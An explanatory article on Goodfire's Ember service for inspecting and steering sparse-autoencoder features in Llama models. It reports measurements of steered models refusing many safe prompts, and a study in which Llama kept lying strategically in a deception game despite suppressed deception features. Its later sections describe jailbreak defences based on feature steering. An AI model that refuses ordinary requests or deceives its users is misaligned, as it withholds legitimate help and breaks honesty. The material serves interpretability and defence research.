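# Goodfire's Ember: a hosted service for inspecting and steering features in Llama models

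## What Ember was and how it found features in Llama

Ember was a hosted programming interface for looking inside two language models and changing how they behave. Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, released it on 23 December 2024 and closed the public service in February 2026. The models were Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Besides generating text like an ordinary hosted model, Ember gave access to "features", patterns in the model's internal numbers with short labels such as "Pirate-related language and themes". A user could search the labels, see which features were active in a conversation, and turn a feature up or down while the model wrote.

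Goodfire was about six months old when it launched Ember, based on the June 2024 founding date given by Contrary Research, an investor's research site. In August it raised $7 million from a group of funds led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, as Deng (2024) reported in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. Eric Ho, the chief executive, had earlier founded the recruiting startup RippleMatch, where Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, was the founding engineer. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, came from DeepMind, where he had founded the team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts make it work. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which means it commits to a public purpose as well as to profit.

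Goodfire released its first public product, a research preview, on 25 September 2024. The preview was a chat window for an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with controls for the model's features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes it in detail. Most interpretability research had reached people only as papers or feature browsers, and Goodfire wanted people to try the technique and find its weak points themselves.

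Ember let programmers build on what Goodfire had offered as a chat window. Goodfire said it wanted to open large-scale interpretability work to more researchers and so speed up work on alignment. Its first partners included the Japanese internet company Rakuten and two AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Goodfire said early partners were using Ember to improve scores on safety benchmarks, look for new scientific knowledge inside specialised models, and study how models represent personal information. It also called Ember the first hosted interface of its kind, but Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for browsing model internals, makes the same claim for its own interface, which it dates to March 2024. Ember differed more clearly in the size of the model it offered, since few outsiders had the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model and record its internals.

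### Why Goodfire did not read the neurons directly

Llama is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Part of each layer consists of simple units called neurons. The obvious way to understand the model would be to work out what each neuron responds to.

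Individual neurons had proved hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) explained that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and lets the concepts overlap. If so, the meaningful unit is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers need a tool to recover these directions. Goodfire accepted this explanation but acknowledged that it was still mostly an intuition, with little evidence from outside toy models.

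The case against neurons looks weaker now than it did in 2024. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features that had replaced them. Goodfire's own researchers have also moved back toward neurons. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that neurons can be described briefly and that their firing is predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

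*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports contrary evidence. It measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number grows roughly twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Goodfire had none of these results when it built Ember. It chose the sparse autoencoder, which it then regarded as the most successful tool available.

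### How the sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many. Goodfire gave its fullest account of the method for the September preview. There the input, $x$, was the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B, one list of numbers per token. An encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function):

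$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$$

Each entry in $h$ is the activation of one feature on that token. The list $h$ is much longer than $x$, by a multiple that the designer picks, so there is room for many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. A decoder then tries to get $x$ back:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}h + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction in activation space, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant.

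Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \beta\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding. The L1 penalty adds up the activations of all the features, so each active feature raises the loss. A larger $\beta$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of $x$. Without the penalty, the network could rebuild $x$ from thousands of features at once, and there would be little reason to expect any of them to mean something on its own. A known flaw is that the penalty is the same for two features at strength one half as for one feature at strength 1. Goodfire thought this explained why it often found "echo" features, near-duplicates that fire on similar inputs.

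Goodfire tuned $\beta$ and copied its other settings from those Anthropic had published in April 2024. Newer designs scored better on some proxy measures, but two of them seemed to produce features that fire very often, and Goodfire preferred to ship something simple.

It tracked two numbers during training. Average L0 is the mean count of features with a nonzero activation on a token. A low L0 means a sparse code, though it does not establish that anyone can interpret the features. Fidelity measures how much the language model suffers when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one:

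$$\mathrm{fidelity}(x) = \frac{l_{SAE}(x)-l(x)}{l_{ablated}(x)-l(x)}$$

Here $l$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $l_{SAE}$ is its loss with the autoencoder inserted, and $l_{ablated}$ is its loss when the autoencoder's output is all zeros. As Goodfire prints the formula, a perfect autoencoder scores 0 and one that is no better than outputting zeros scores 1, which is the reverse of what a reader would expect from the name. For example, if the ordinary loss is 2.0, the loss with the autoencoder is 2.3 and the loss with zeros is 12.0, the score is 0.3 divided by 10, or 0.03.

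### Training on conversations

Goodfire ran text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the activations for every token. It then shuffled the activations so that each training batch mixed tokens from different conversations.

The choice of chat data mattered because features from an autoencoder trained on ordinary web text, though interesting, transferred less well to chat. Goodfire conjectured that a chat model stores important information, such as the style of the coming reply, on the special tokens that mark the change from one speaker to the next. Web pages don't contain those tokens, so an autoencoder trained on web pages never learns the features found on them. Goodfire also tried mixtures of chat, instructions and web text. These gave more varied features but also more "dead" ones, which never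 activate. The team's impression, for which it offered no measurements, was that the surviving features were worse targets for editing. It guessed that spreading the same amount of data over more topics gave each feature too little training.

Goodfire trained new autoencoders for Ember itself, and much less is public about them. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* lists layer 19 and an average L0 (the number of features active on a token) of 91 for the 8B model, and layer 50 and an average L0 of 121 for the 70B model. Goodfire trained both on LMSYS-Chat-1M. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which used both autoencoders, puts the number of features in each at about 65,000. On an average token, roughly one feature in 700 is active in the 8B autoencoder and one in 540 in the 70B one.

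In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire called its methods "broadly consistent" with those of the preview. The equations above therefore probably still apply, but neither announcement gives the value of $\beta$ or a fidelity score. Goodfire did describe a practical test, in which it steered the models towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate or sounding anxious, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, score the replies from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance.

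### How the features got their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. For each feature in the preview that was not dead, Goodfire collected pieces of text that activated it and asked Claude what they had in common. The examples came from across the range of activation strengths, which guards against labels that fit only the strongest cases.

Goodfire then tested the labels in two ways. In the easier test, it gave a language model a label, a text that activated the feature and a "distractor" text that did not, and the model had to pick the text that matched the label. Guessing would succeed half the time. For the harder test, Goodfire used an embedding space, where texts of similar meaning lie close together, to find the ten labels nearest to each label. It then gave the model the original label with one true example and three distractors, so guessing would succeed a quarter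 of the time, and repeated this ten times for each feature. Goodfire concluded that its labels could be used to tell even similar features apart.

Both tests measure whether a label predicts when a feature is active. A feature also affects what the model writes next, and the label may not describe that effect. The problem is worst on punctuation and special tokens, where, according to Goodfire, many of the most influential features fire. Claude would see a set of texts that all activate the feature at, say, the end of the user's turn. It would reasonably conclude that the feature is about the ends of turns, and miss what the feature stores about the preceding conversation. Such a label could still do well against random distractors, because it predicts where the feature fires. Goodfire proposed labeling features by experiment, raising or removing each one and observing how the output changes.

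DeLeeuw and colleagues independently tested how useful the labels were. They had Llama 3.3 70B play a social deduction game that it could win by lying about its secret role. Using Goodfire's dashboard, they searched for features with labels about deception and turned them fully down, and some of them fully up. The model kept lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The labels may have been wrong, or the autoencoder may not have captured whatever produces a strategic lie. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers call the results preliminary. A third possibility is that the features represented deception as a topic. Claude wrote the labels from texts that activated each feature, and those texts may have discussed lying without being lies.

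### Finding features in practice

Goodfire's documentation includes a notebook, made shortly before the launch, that records a session on Llama 3 8B and its real outputs. According to Goodfire's reference for the features interface, Ember offered the same operations on the larger model.

The simplest operation was search. The user typed a phrase, and the service returned the features whose labels were closest to it in meaning. A search for pirates returned "Pirate-related language and themes" first, followed by features for pirate characters in fiction and games, instructions to play a pirate, mischief, and rum. Search didn't use the model's activations, so a badly labeled feature was hard to find this way even if it was important to how the model worked.

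Inspection started from a conversation instead. In the notebook the user writes "Hola amigo" and the assistant answers "Hola!". The five most active features were these:

| Label | Activation |
|---|---|
| Spanish greeting 'Hola' triggering Spanish language responses | 3.31 |
| The model's turn to speak in multilingual conversations | 1.89 |
| Spanish 'hola mundo' in programming examples | 1.59 |
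| Multilingual greetings and conversation starters | 1.46 |
| End of model's response, user's turn to speak | 0.82 |

Most of this makes sense, but the label in the third row is presumably too narrow, since nobody in the conversation was programming and the feature also responds to a plain "hola". Two of the five features concern whose turn it is to speak, which fits Goodfire's point about special tokens.

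A user could also inspect only chosen features. Goodfire searched for "animals such as whales" and checked the five results on a short exchange about whales being cetaceans. The whale feature scored 2.49 and a wildlife feature 0.63. The other three scored zero, including one for the characteristics and behaviour of animals, "especially mammals", even though the exchange was about a mammal. A feature picked by its label alone may therefore score zero on text that fits the label.

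In Ember's version, the user could combine a feature's activations over a conversation by counting the tokens on which the feature was active (the default) or by taking the mean, maximum or sum. Another call exported the full table of activations, with one row per token and one column per feature, for use in classifiers. Goodfire's *Quickstart* also suggests looking at single tokens, such as the punchline of a joke.

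Contrast took two sets of conversations and returned the features that distinguished them. In the notebook, both sets open with the same greeting. One continues with a stock offer of help, the other with a joke about an alligator in a vest. The top three features for the second set were one for telling a joke, one for repetitive joke patterns, and one labeled "The user's turn to speak in a conversation". Goodfire warned that a naive contrast turns up many spurious features. This one appeared because the notebook enters the joke as a second message from the user, where the other set has a message from the assistant. The method found a real difference between the examples, but not the intended one, and a single pair of conversations can't average out such accidents. Goodfire's fix was to let the user describe the goal in a few words and re-sort the results by how well their labels matched,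 which makes the results depend on the labels again.

The September preview had used a more causal method. Goodfire took a token the model had just produced and computed how sensitive its score was to each feature at each earlier position. The score was the token's logit, the raw number that a model turns into a probability, minus the average logit over all tokens. Subtracting the average kept out features that raise every token's logit equally. Goodfire then added up each feature's sensitivities over all positions and treated the top-ranked features as candidates for editing. For Ember, the *Quickstart* recommends search, contrast and Auto Steer, a tool that chose edits from a short description.

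### What Goodfire removed and what it released

Before the launch, Goodfire filtered out features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, so users never had the complete catalogue. Goodfire reported in its post on the 70B model that it had removed about 30% of features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features as well as harmful ones, and Goodfire did not give separate counts, so the gap between the models may have little to do with harmful content. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which the autoencoders had picked up from the chat data. Safety researchers, who might need these features, could ask for access by email.

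On 10 January 2025 Goodfire published both autoencoders on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, again without the toxic features. Anyone with enough hardware could now compute feature activations without Goodfire's servers, but the model cards referred readers to Ember for the labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues, for example, used labelled features for the 8B model through Ember and unlabelled ones for the 70B model on their own machine. Neuronpedia has since generated its own automatic labels for the 70B autoencoder and offers inspection and steering with it, as Neuronpedia's *fall update* announced. The platform still listed the autoencoder in November 2026.

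### What the catalogue misses

Some of what Llama computes has no feature at all. The rebuilt activation is never exact, and the remainder is the reconstruction error, $\epsilon$:

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$$

Nothing in $\epsilon$ has a label, and users cannot find any of it through search or inspection. When a user of the preview edited a feature, the software changed $\hat{x}$ and added the old $\epsilon$ back in, so the edit left this part of the model unchanged. Goodfire acknowledged that its autoencoders capture only a fraction of the model's computation. It did not know whether the cause was fundamental, such as concepts that do not correspond to directions, or more mundane, but it cited early evidence that making autoencoders bigger would not be enough.

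The training data also limited which features the autoencoder could find. The 70B autoencoder was trained only on internet chat, so it had little to learn from on subjects that seldom come up there, even if Llama itself handles them well. Goodfire was still surprised by how much the autoencoder learned, including clusters of features for biomedicine, physics, programming, cognitive biases and the sounds of words.

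Ember also read each model at a single layer. An autoencoder at one layer captures only part of a concept that takes shape over several, and Goodfire suspected that this was why editing some features worked well while editing others with very similar labels did almost nothing. Ember used the same autoencoder for steering and classification, although the best choice seemed to differ between them. In Goodfire's experience, steering worked best with narrow, very sparse autoencoders near the middle of the model, but it expected classification to work best with wide ones nearer the beginning or the end.

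## Changing a model's style with feature edits and Auto Steer

Most people change a chatbot's style by telling it what they want. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, which Ho wrote a month before Ember's launch, argues for a more direct method. It describes prompting as an attempt to activate certain features inside the model without seeing which ones respond. Feature steering lets the developer set those features directly by changing their values while the model runs. Goodfire presented it as a supplement to prompting. Developers would still write a careful system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and would turn to features when further rewording stopped helping or began to cause other problems.

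Goodfire's main example was conciseness. It argued that an instruction to be concise is either present or absent, whereas a feature's strength can be varied continuously, and it charted how the average length of replies changed with the setting. A company with ten types of customer could then keep one prompt and adjust the features for each type. The argument is stronger for qualities that have no units, such as warmth or formality, because a prompt can also control length by asking for fifty words or two hundred. Goodfire also thought steering could often replace fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), except for teaching the model new facts.

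### The arithmetic of an edit

An edit changes the list of feature activations from $h$ to $\tilde{h}$ and leaves the constant and the reconstruction error alone:

$$x = W_{dec}h + b_{dec} + \epsilon \qquad\qquad \tilde{x} = W_{dec}\tilde{h} + b_{dec} + \epsilon$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the constant and the error:

$$\tilde{x} - x = W_{dec}(\tilde{h} - h)$$

Suppose a user raises one feature from 0.1 to 0.6. Every other entry of $\tilde{h} - h$ is zero, so the software adds $0.5\,d$ to the residual stream, where $d$ is the feature's direction (its column of $W_{dec}$). The later layers then use the altered values. The model's weights stay the same, so removing the edit restores the original behaviour.

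According to Goodfire's source code, an early version of Ember's Python library could edit a feature in two ways. The default, "nudge", added a fixed amount to the feature's current value. "Pin" held the feature at a fixed value. If a feature's value is 0.1 on one token and 0.3 on the next, a nudge of 0.5 changes these to 0.6 and 0.8, while a pin at 0.6 sets both to 0.6.

In the September preview, Goodfire limited each edit to between plus and minus the largest activation it had seen for that feature while labelling. An encoder never outputs a negative activation, but a user could set one to block a feature. For Ember, Goodfire recommended values between −1 and 1, and in its example it set formal writing to 0.5 and casual writing to −0.3. These values were probably fractions of each feature's maximum too, since the early library stored that maximum with every edit. If so, a nudge of 0.5 on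 a feature with a maximum of 4 would add two times the feature's direction vector.

### Why some edits do nothing

The preview used gradient attribution to find candidate features for editing, ranking them by how sensitive the latest token's score was to each one. Goodfire summed each feature's sensitivities over all positions because taking the largest one, or showing positions separately, was much less reliable. It also used raw scores instead of log-probabilities. A token's log-probability rises when the model scores that token higher or the alternatives lower, and Goodfire found the resulting mix of features confusing.

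A gradient describes the effect of a very small change on one token. Changing a model's style requires a large change that works across the whole reply, so a high-ranked feature was only a candidate. Some candidates did almost nothing, and Goodfire suspected that the model builds these features over several layers. If so, the layers after the edit would still contribute as usual, and only part of the feature would change.

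Suppressing a behaviour was also harder than encouraging it. Turning up one feature was normally enough to encourage a behaviour, but suppressing one often required setting several near-duplicate features to negative values. Goodfire tentatively attributed this to self-repair, in which later parts of the network restore a missing signal. The same process might amplify a feature that a user has turned up.

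McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, observed a more visible kind of recovery with Goodfire's autoencoders. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while boosting a feature for human body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability. It restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of replies, compared with less than 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because these corrections appear in the text, they only loosely support Goodfire's conjecture about hidden repair. For the 70B model, McKenzie and colleagues also got better results by applying the edits at layer 33 than at layer 50, where Goodfire had trained the autoencoder. Ember's choice of layer may therefore have made its steering less effective.

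*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed another reason why edits fail and tested it on Google's Gemma 2 models. It distinguished "input features", which detect a pattern in the text, from "output features", which push the model towards particular words. Boosting an input feature that responded to the word "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Boosting an output feature for hair led the model to mention hair in a fluent sentence, provided the strength was right. Few features scored highly in both roles. Goodfire's labels describe when a feature is active, so a feature with an accurate label could still be useless to edit.

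### Talking like a pirate

Goodfire's best-documented style edit used a single feature, for pirate speech. In its post on the 70B model, Goodfire raised this feature in steps while asking Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy. Claude scored each reply from 0 to 100 for being coherent and sounding like a pirate.

At a strength of 0.4, the reply had a few touches of pirate speech. At about 0.5, the style changed completely and Claude's score for the reply jumped. Most facts were still correct at 0.6, though the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model converted astronomical quantities into nautical units such as knots, with far smaller numbers. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but Claude still gave the reply a high score.

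The useful range was therefore narrow, and most of it lay well below the maximum of 1 that Goodfire's documentation suggested. Goodfire did not know how a style edit damages factual recall. The score at 1.4 was high because Goodfire had asked Claude about coherence and style, and a fluent answer in pirate style can satisfy both even if its astronomy is invented. Goodfire suggested adding a check on facts, but warned that evaluations of this kind might have other flaws and that people still needed to read the outputs.

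### How Auto Steer chose its edits

A user of Ember had tens of thousands of features to choose from, each with its own useful range. Goodfire built Auto Steer to find both the features and the strengths from a short description such as "be funny". Goodfire's *Auto Steer* lists four steps:

1. Generate contrasting examples, some with the behaviour and some without it.
2. Identify the features that best distinguish the two groups.
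3. Choose a value for each of these features.
4. Return the features and values as a set of edits.

Users could add their own edits, combine several Auto Steer results, or apply the edits only when a condition was met. Goodfire advised them to write specific descriptions, test the results, and adjust the number of features.

The documentation leaves out much of what an outsider would need to reproduce the tool. Goodfire did not specify which model wrote the examples, how many it wrote, or how the software ranked the features. Most importantly, Goodfire described the values from the third step as "optimal" for encouraging the behaviour but did not explain what it optimised, or whether it penalised incoherent or false replies. A search that rewarded only pirate speech could easily settle on a strength that makes the model get the astronomy wrong.

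The second step also has a known weakness when it simply takes the features with the highest statistical association with a behaviour, as is common. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this practice across several methods and tasks and found that the top-ranked features were not the best ones to steer with. One reason may be that an autoencoder splits a concept among several features, and a ranking can miss some that would work about as well.

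### Auto Steer on exam questions

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed outside test of Auto Steer in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They chose 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with three from each of its 57 subjects. They then wrote 14 descriptions of behaviour. Ten were harmless (funny, professional, creative, concise, empathetic, educational, skeptical, motivational, technical and diplomatic), and four were related to safety (persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading).

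Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question for every behaviour in four conditions, for a total of 9,576 replies per model. The control prompt contained only the question. Simple prompting added the description of the behaviour. Auto Steer edited the features and left the prompt unchanged, and the combined condition used both the description and Auto Steer. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the replies for behaviour and coherence on scales with a maximum of 5.

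| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Simple prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Combined | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | Control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Simple prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Combined | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

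Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered the 8B model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the 70B model's by about 13.

Individual behaviours differed widely from the averages. Answers to exam questions were already professional in tone, scoring 4.9 in the control condition, so steering could add almost nothing. Humour and emotion started near 1, and Auto Steer typically raised such behaviours to between 4 and 5, but these edits were also among the most damaging to accuracy. The 8B model's accuracy fell to 32% when it was steered to be funny and 33% when it was steered to be emotional. With the "educational" edit it fell to 25%, about the same as guessing among four options. The 70B model lost less accuracy overall, but it fell to 36% with the "motivational" edit.

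Goodfire claimed that steering adds something to a prompt, which can be tested by comparing the combined condition with prompting alone. The claim holds for behaviour on both models, where adding steering raised the score by 0.88 points on the 8B model and 0.23 on the 70B. It also lowered accuracy by 13 and 8 percentage points, respectively. Sprejer and colleagues called the evidence on additive effects inconclusive because the combined condition scored lower on behaviour than Auto Steer alone on the 70B model. But that comparison tests whether a prompt adds to steering, which Goodfire had not claimed. The prompt did limit the damage from steering, since both models were more accurate and more coherent in the combined condition than with Auto Steer alone.

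Prompting barely worked, raising the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02. Some behaviours were already near the top of the scale, and the exam format may have discouraged the others. Auto Steer therefore beat a brief instruction in a setting that suits few of these styles, which is weaker evidence than beating a carefully written prompt would be. Sprejer and colleagues also blame the steering mechanism for the lost accuracy, because prompting for the same behaviours did not reduce accuracy. But prompting hardly changed the model's style, so this result is little evidence that a larger change in style would have left accuracy intact.

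Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and incoherent replies were the most likely to lack it. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect broken formatting rather than lost knowledge. The same rule accounts for part of the correlation of about 0.3 between coherence and accuracy. The researchers did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, but accuracy, which doesn't depend on the judge, also fell.

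Edit strength is the biggest open question, because they tested only the default. Most users would have encountered that setting, but the pirate example shows how much difference a lower strength can make. McKenzie and colleagues found that a uniform strength steers some features too strongly and others too weakly, so a single default is unlikely to suit all 14 behaviours.

Sprejer had run a smaller test of Auto Steer in January 2025, with ten behaviours and thirty prompts for each. Most of the prompts were ordinary requests, such as explaining how a computer works or writing a story about a cat. Prompting matched or beat Auto Steer on most behaviours and kept the replies coherent, while Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The later test had the opposite result on behaviour, perhaps because its exam questions put prompting at a disadvantage, but Goodfire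 also updated its software after the first test.

The smaller test also tried another way of choosing features. Ember's search returned the ten features closest to the description, and Llama 3.3 70B picked three of them and set their strengths. On the 70B model, this generally beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, which suggests that Auto Steer's choices were part of the problem and that the same catalogue contained better ones. The evidence is thin, since the test was a week-long project whose author described the results as directional. It is also not independent of the exam study, because the two share an author and used the same judge model.

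### Steering and prompting in other models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, did vary the strength. It tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models with autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection. For each concept, it tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on half of the test instructions, and reported results on the other half. A judge model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

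Prompting averaged 0.89, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, averaged 0.62. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.17, below the 0.24 of a very simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Raising the strength made every steering method worse at following instructions. A poor default therefore probably does not fully explain Auto Steer's losses. However, AxBench did not test Ember, and it steered one feature at a time towards concepts that were often narrower than a style. Wu and colleagues also accepted that poor automatic labels partly caused the low scores.

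Later work has recovered some of the lost performance by choosing features better. Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the output and scored 0.55 and 0.47 at two layers of the larger Gemma model, where AxBench had reported 0.19 and 0.14. They described this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their own unfiltered features had already scored 0.29 and 0.39, so filtering raised the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

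Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. When each feature had its own strength, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained behind prompting. Their test was easier in one respect, because they kept the fifty best matches between features and tags, whereas a user of Ember started with a behaviour and had to find a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen still regard steering as a form of controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

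The result most favourable to Goodfire's original idea comes from *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), which studied personality, a subject closer to style than most of AxBench's concepts. The paper reports that steering vectors built with sparse autoencoders could strengthen either pole of a personality trait in most cases, with almost no loss of performance. If this holds more widely, steering with autoencoders can avoid the damage that Auto Steer caused. Some of the relevant features were active on commas, periods and conjunctions, much like the influential features that Goodfire's labels described poorly.

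## Blocking jailbreaks, protecting private information and classifying text

Ember could also apply an edit only when a chosen feature passed a threshold, which Goodfire called conditional steering. Goodfire proposed this for safety, where a developer wants the model to behave differently in only a small number of conversations. If ordinary conversations rarely pass the threshold, the model mostly runs unedited, whereas a style edit and its side effects apply to every reply.

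### Raising the refusal feature

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. According to Goodfire's launch announcement, its defence detected a jailbreak pattern in the features and then turned up the model's refusal feature. If $h_t$ is the trigger feature and $\tau$ the threshold, a conditional edit changes the residual stream as follows:

$$\tilde{x} - x = \begin{cases} W_{dec}(\tilde{h} - h) & \text{if } h_t > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

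The example in Goodfire's *Quickstart* made the model funnier whenever it talked like a pirate. A related command stopped the reply if the pirate features rose above 0.75. Users who didn't know which features to watch could describe the condition in words, and a tool called AutoConditional would choose the features and the threshold.

Goodfire tested the defence with jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. *Jailbreak Resistance*, the documentation page for the demonstration, describes a drastic reduction in successful jailbreaks, but neither that page nor the text of the announcement gives a success rate before or after. Goodfire also claimed that the defence worked "without affecting performance, latency or cost", but gave no figures.

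*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when a refusal feature is always turned up. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, trained their own autoencoder on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They collected the 52 features active on at least two tokens of a single refusal, tried each on 250 prompts, and chose the one that raised refusals most. They then held this feature at a fixed value, as Ember's "pin" does.

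The table shows refusals on WildGuard, a set of safe and harmful prompts that includes jailbreaks. It also shows accuracy on the MMLU exam and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the last row, the researchers steered only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe.

| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
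| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Feature held at 12, unsafe prompts only | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

Constant steering made the model much safer but much worse at other tasks. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far too often. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. Steering a feature for philosophy caused comparable or larger losses and led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from strong feature edits in general, not from a conflict between safety and ability.

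O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, one of Ember's two models, with another autoencoder of their own. The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the steering strength. Holding one feature at 1.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 73%, which still left more than a quarter unrefused, while accuracy fell by about two points on MMLU and rose slightly on GSM8K. At 3, refusals reached 82%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79% to 7%.

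### Does a condition solve the problem?

Conditional steering restored nearly all of Phi-3 Mini's lost accuracy, and refusals of safe prompts fell back to 9%. But it protected the model less than constant steering did, because the classifier missed some harmful prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts rose by 28 percentage points, compared with 38 for constant steering.

This supports Goodfire's idea more than its specific claim. The trigger in this experiment was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which is larger than Phi-3 Mini and adds time and expense. It also came from the creators of WildGuard, so it may have been unusually good at recognising these prompts. Ember's trigger was a feature, which takes little computation to check once the autoencoder is running, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test that kind of trigger.

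Multiplying the refusal feature by a constant makes the size of the edit depend on how active the feature already is. With a multiplier of 500, refusals of harmful prompts in a second test set rose by only one percentage point, and MMLU accuracy fell to 1.8%. The feature was apparently somewhat active on ordinary exam questions, and multiplication amplified this activity enough to disrupt the answers. A threshold might exclude such weak activity, but a developer would have to test it on a lot of harmless text.

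Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, obtained better results without a condition by choosing the features differently. They started with 2,020 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. For each pair, they averaged the feature activations over the tokens of the request itself, which appear in both versions, and took the difference:

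$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{plain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

A feature with a consistent difference is one that the jailbreak changes. The researchers used a statistical test to find these features, ranked them, and shifted the top ones back towards their values in the plain request, which a safety-trained model is more likely to refuse. With $\Delta$ as the average of $d$ over all pairs, $m$ as a list of ones and zeros that selects the features, and $\alpha$ as the strength, the edit is:

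$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,W_{dec}(m \odot \Delta)$$

Everything after $x$ is constant, so a developer can compute it once and add it while the model runs, without running the autoencoder. Goodfire's claim about latency and cost is therefore realistic for a fixed edit, though a conditional edit still has to compute its trigger.

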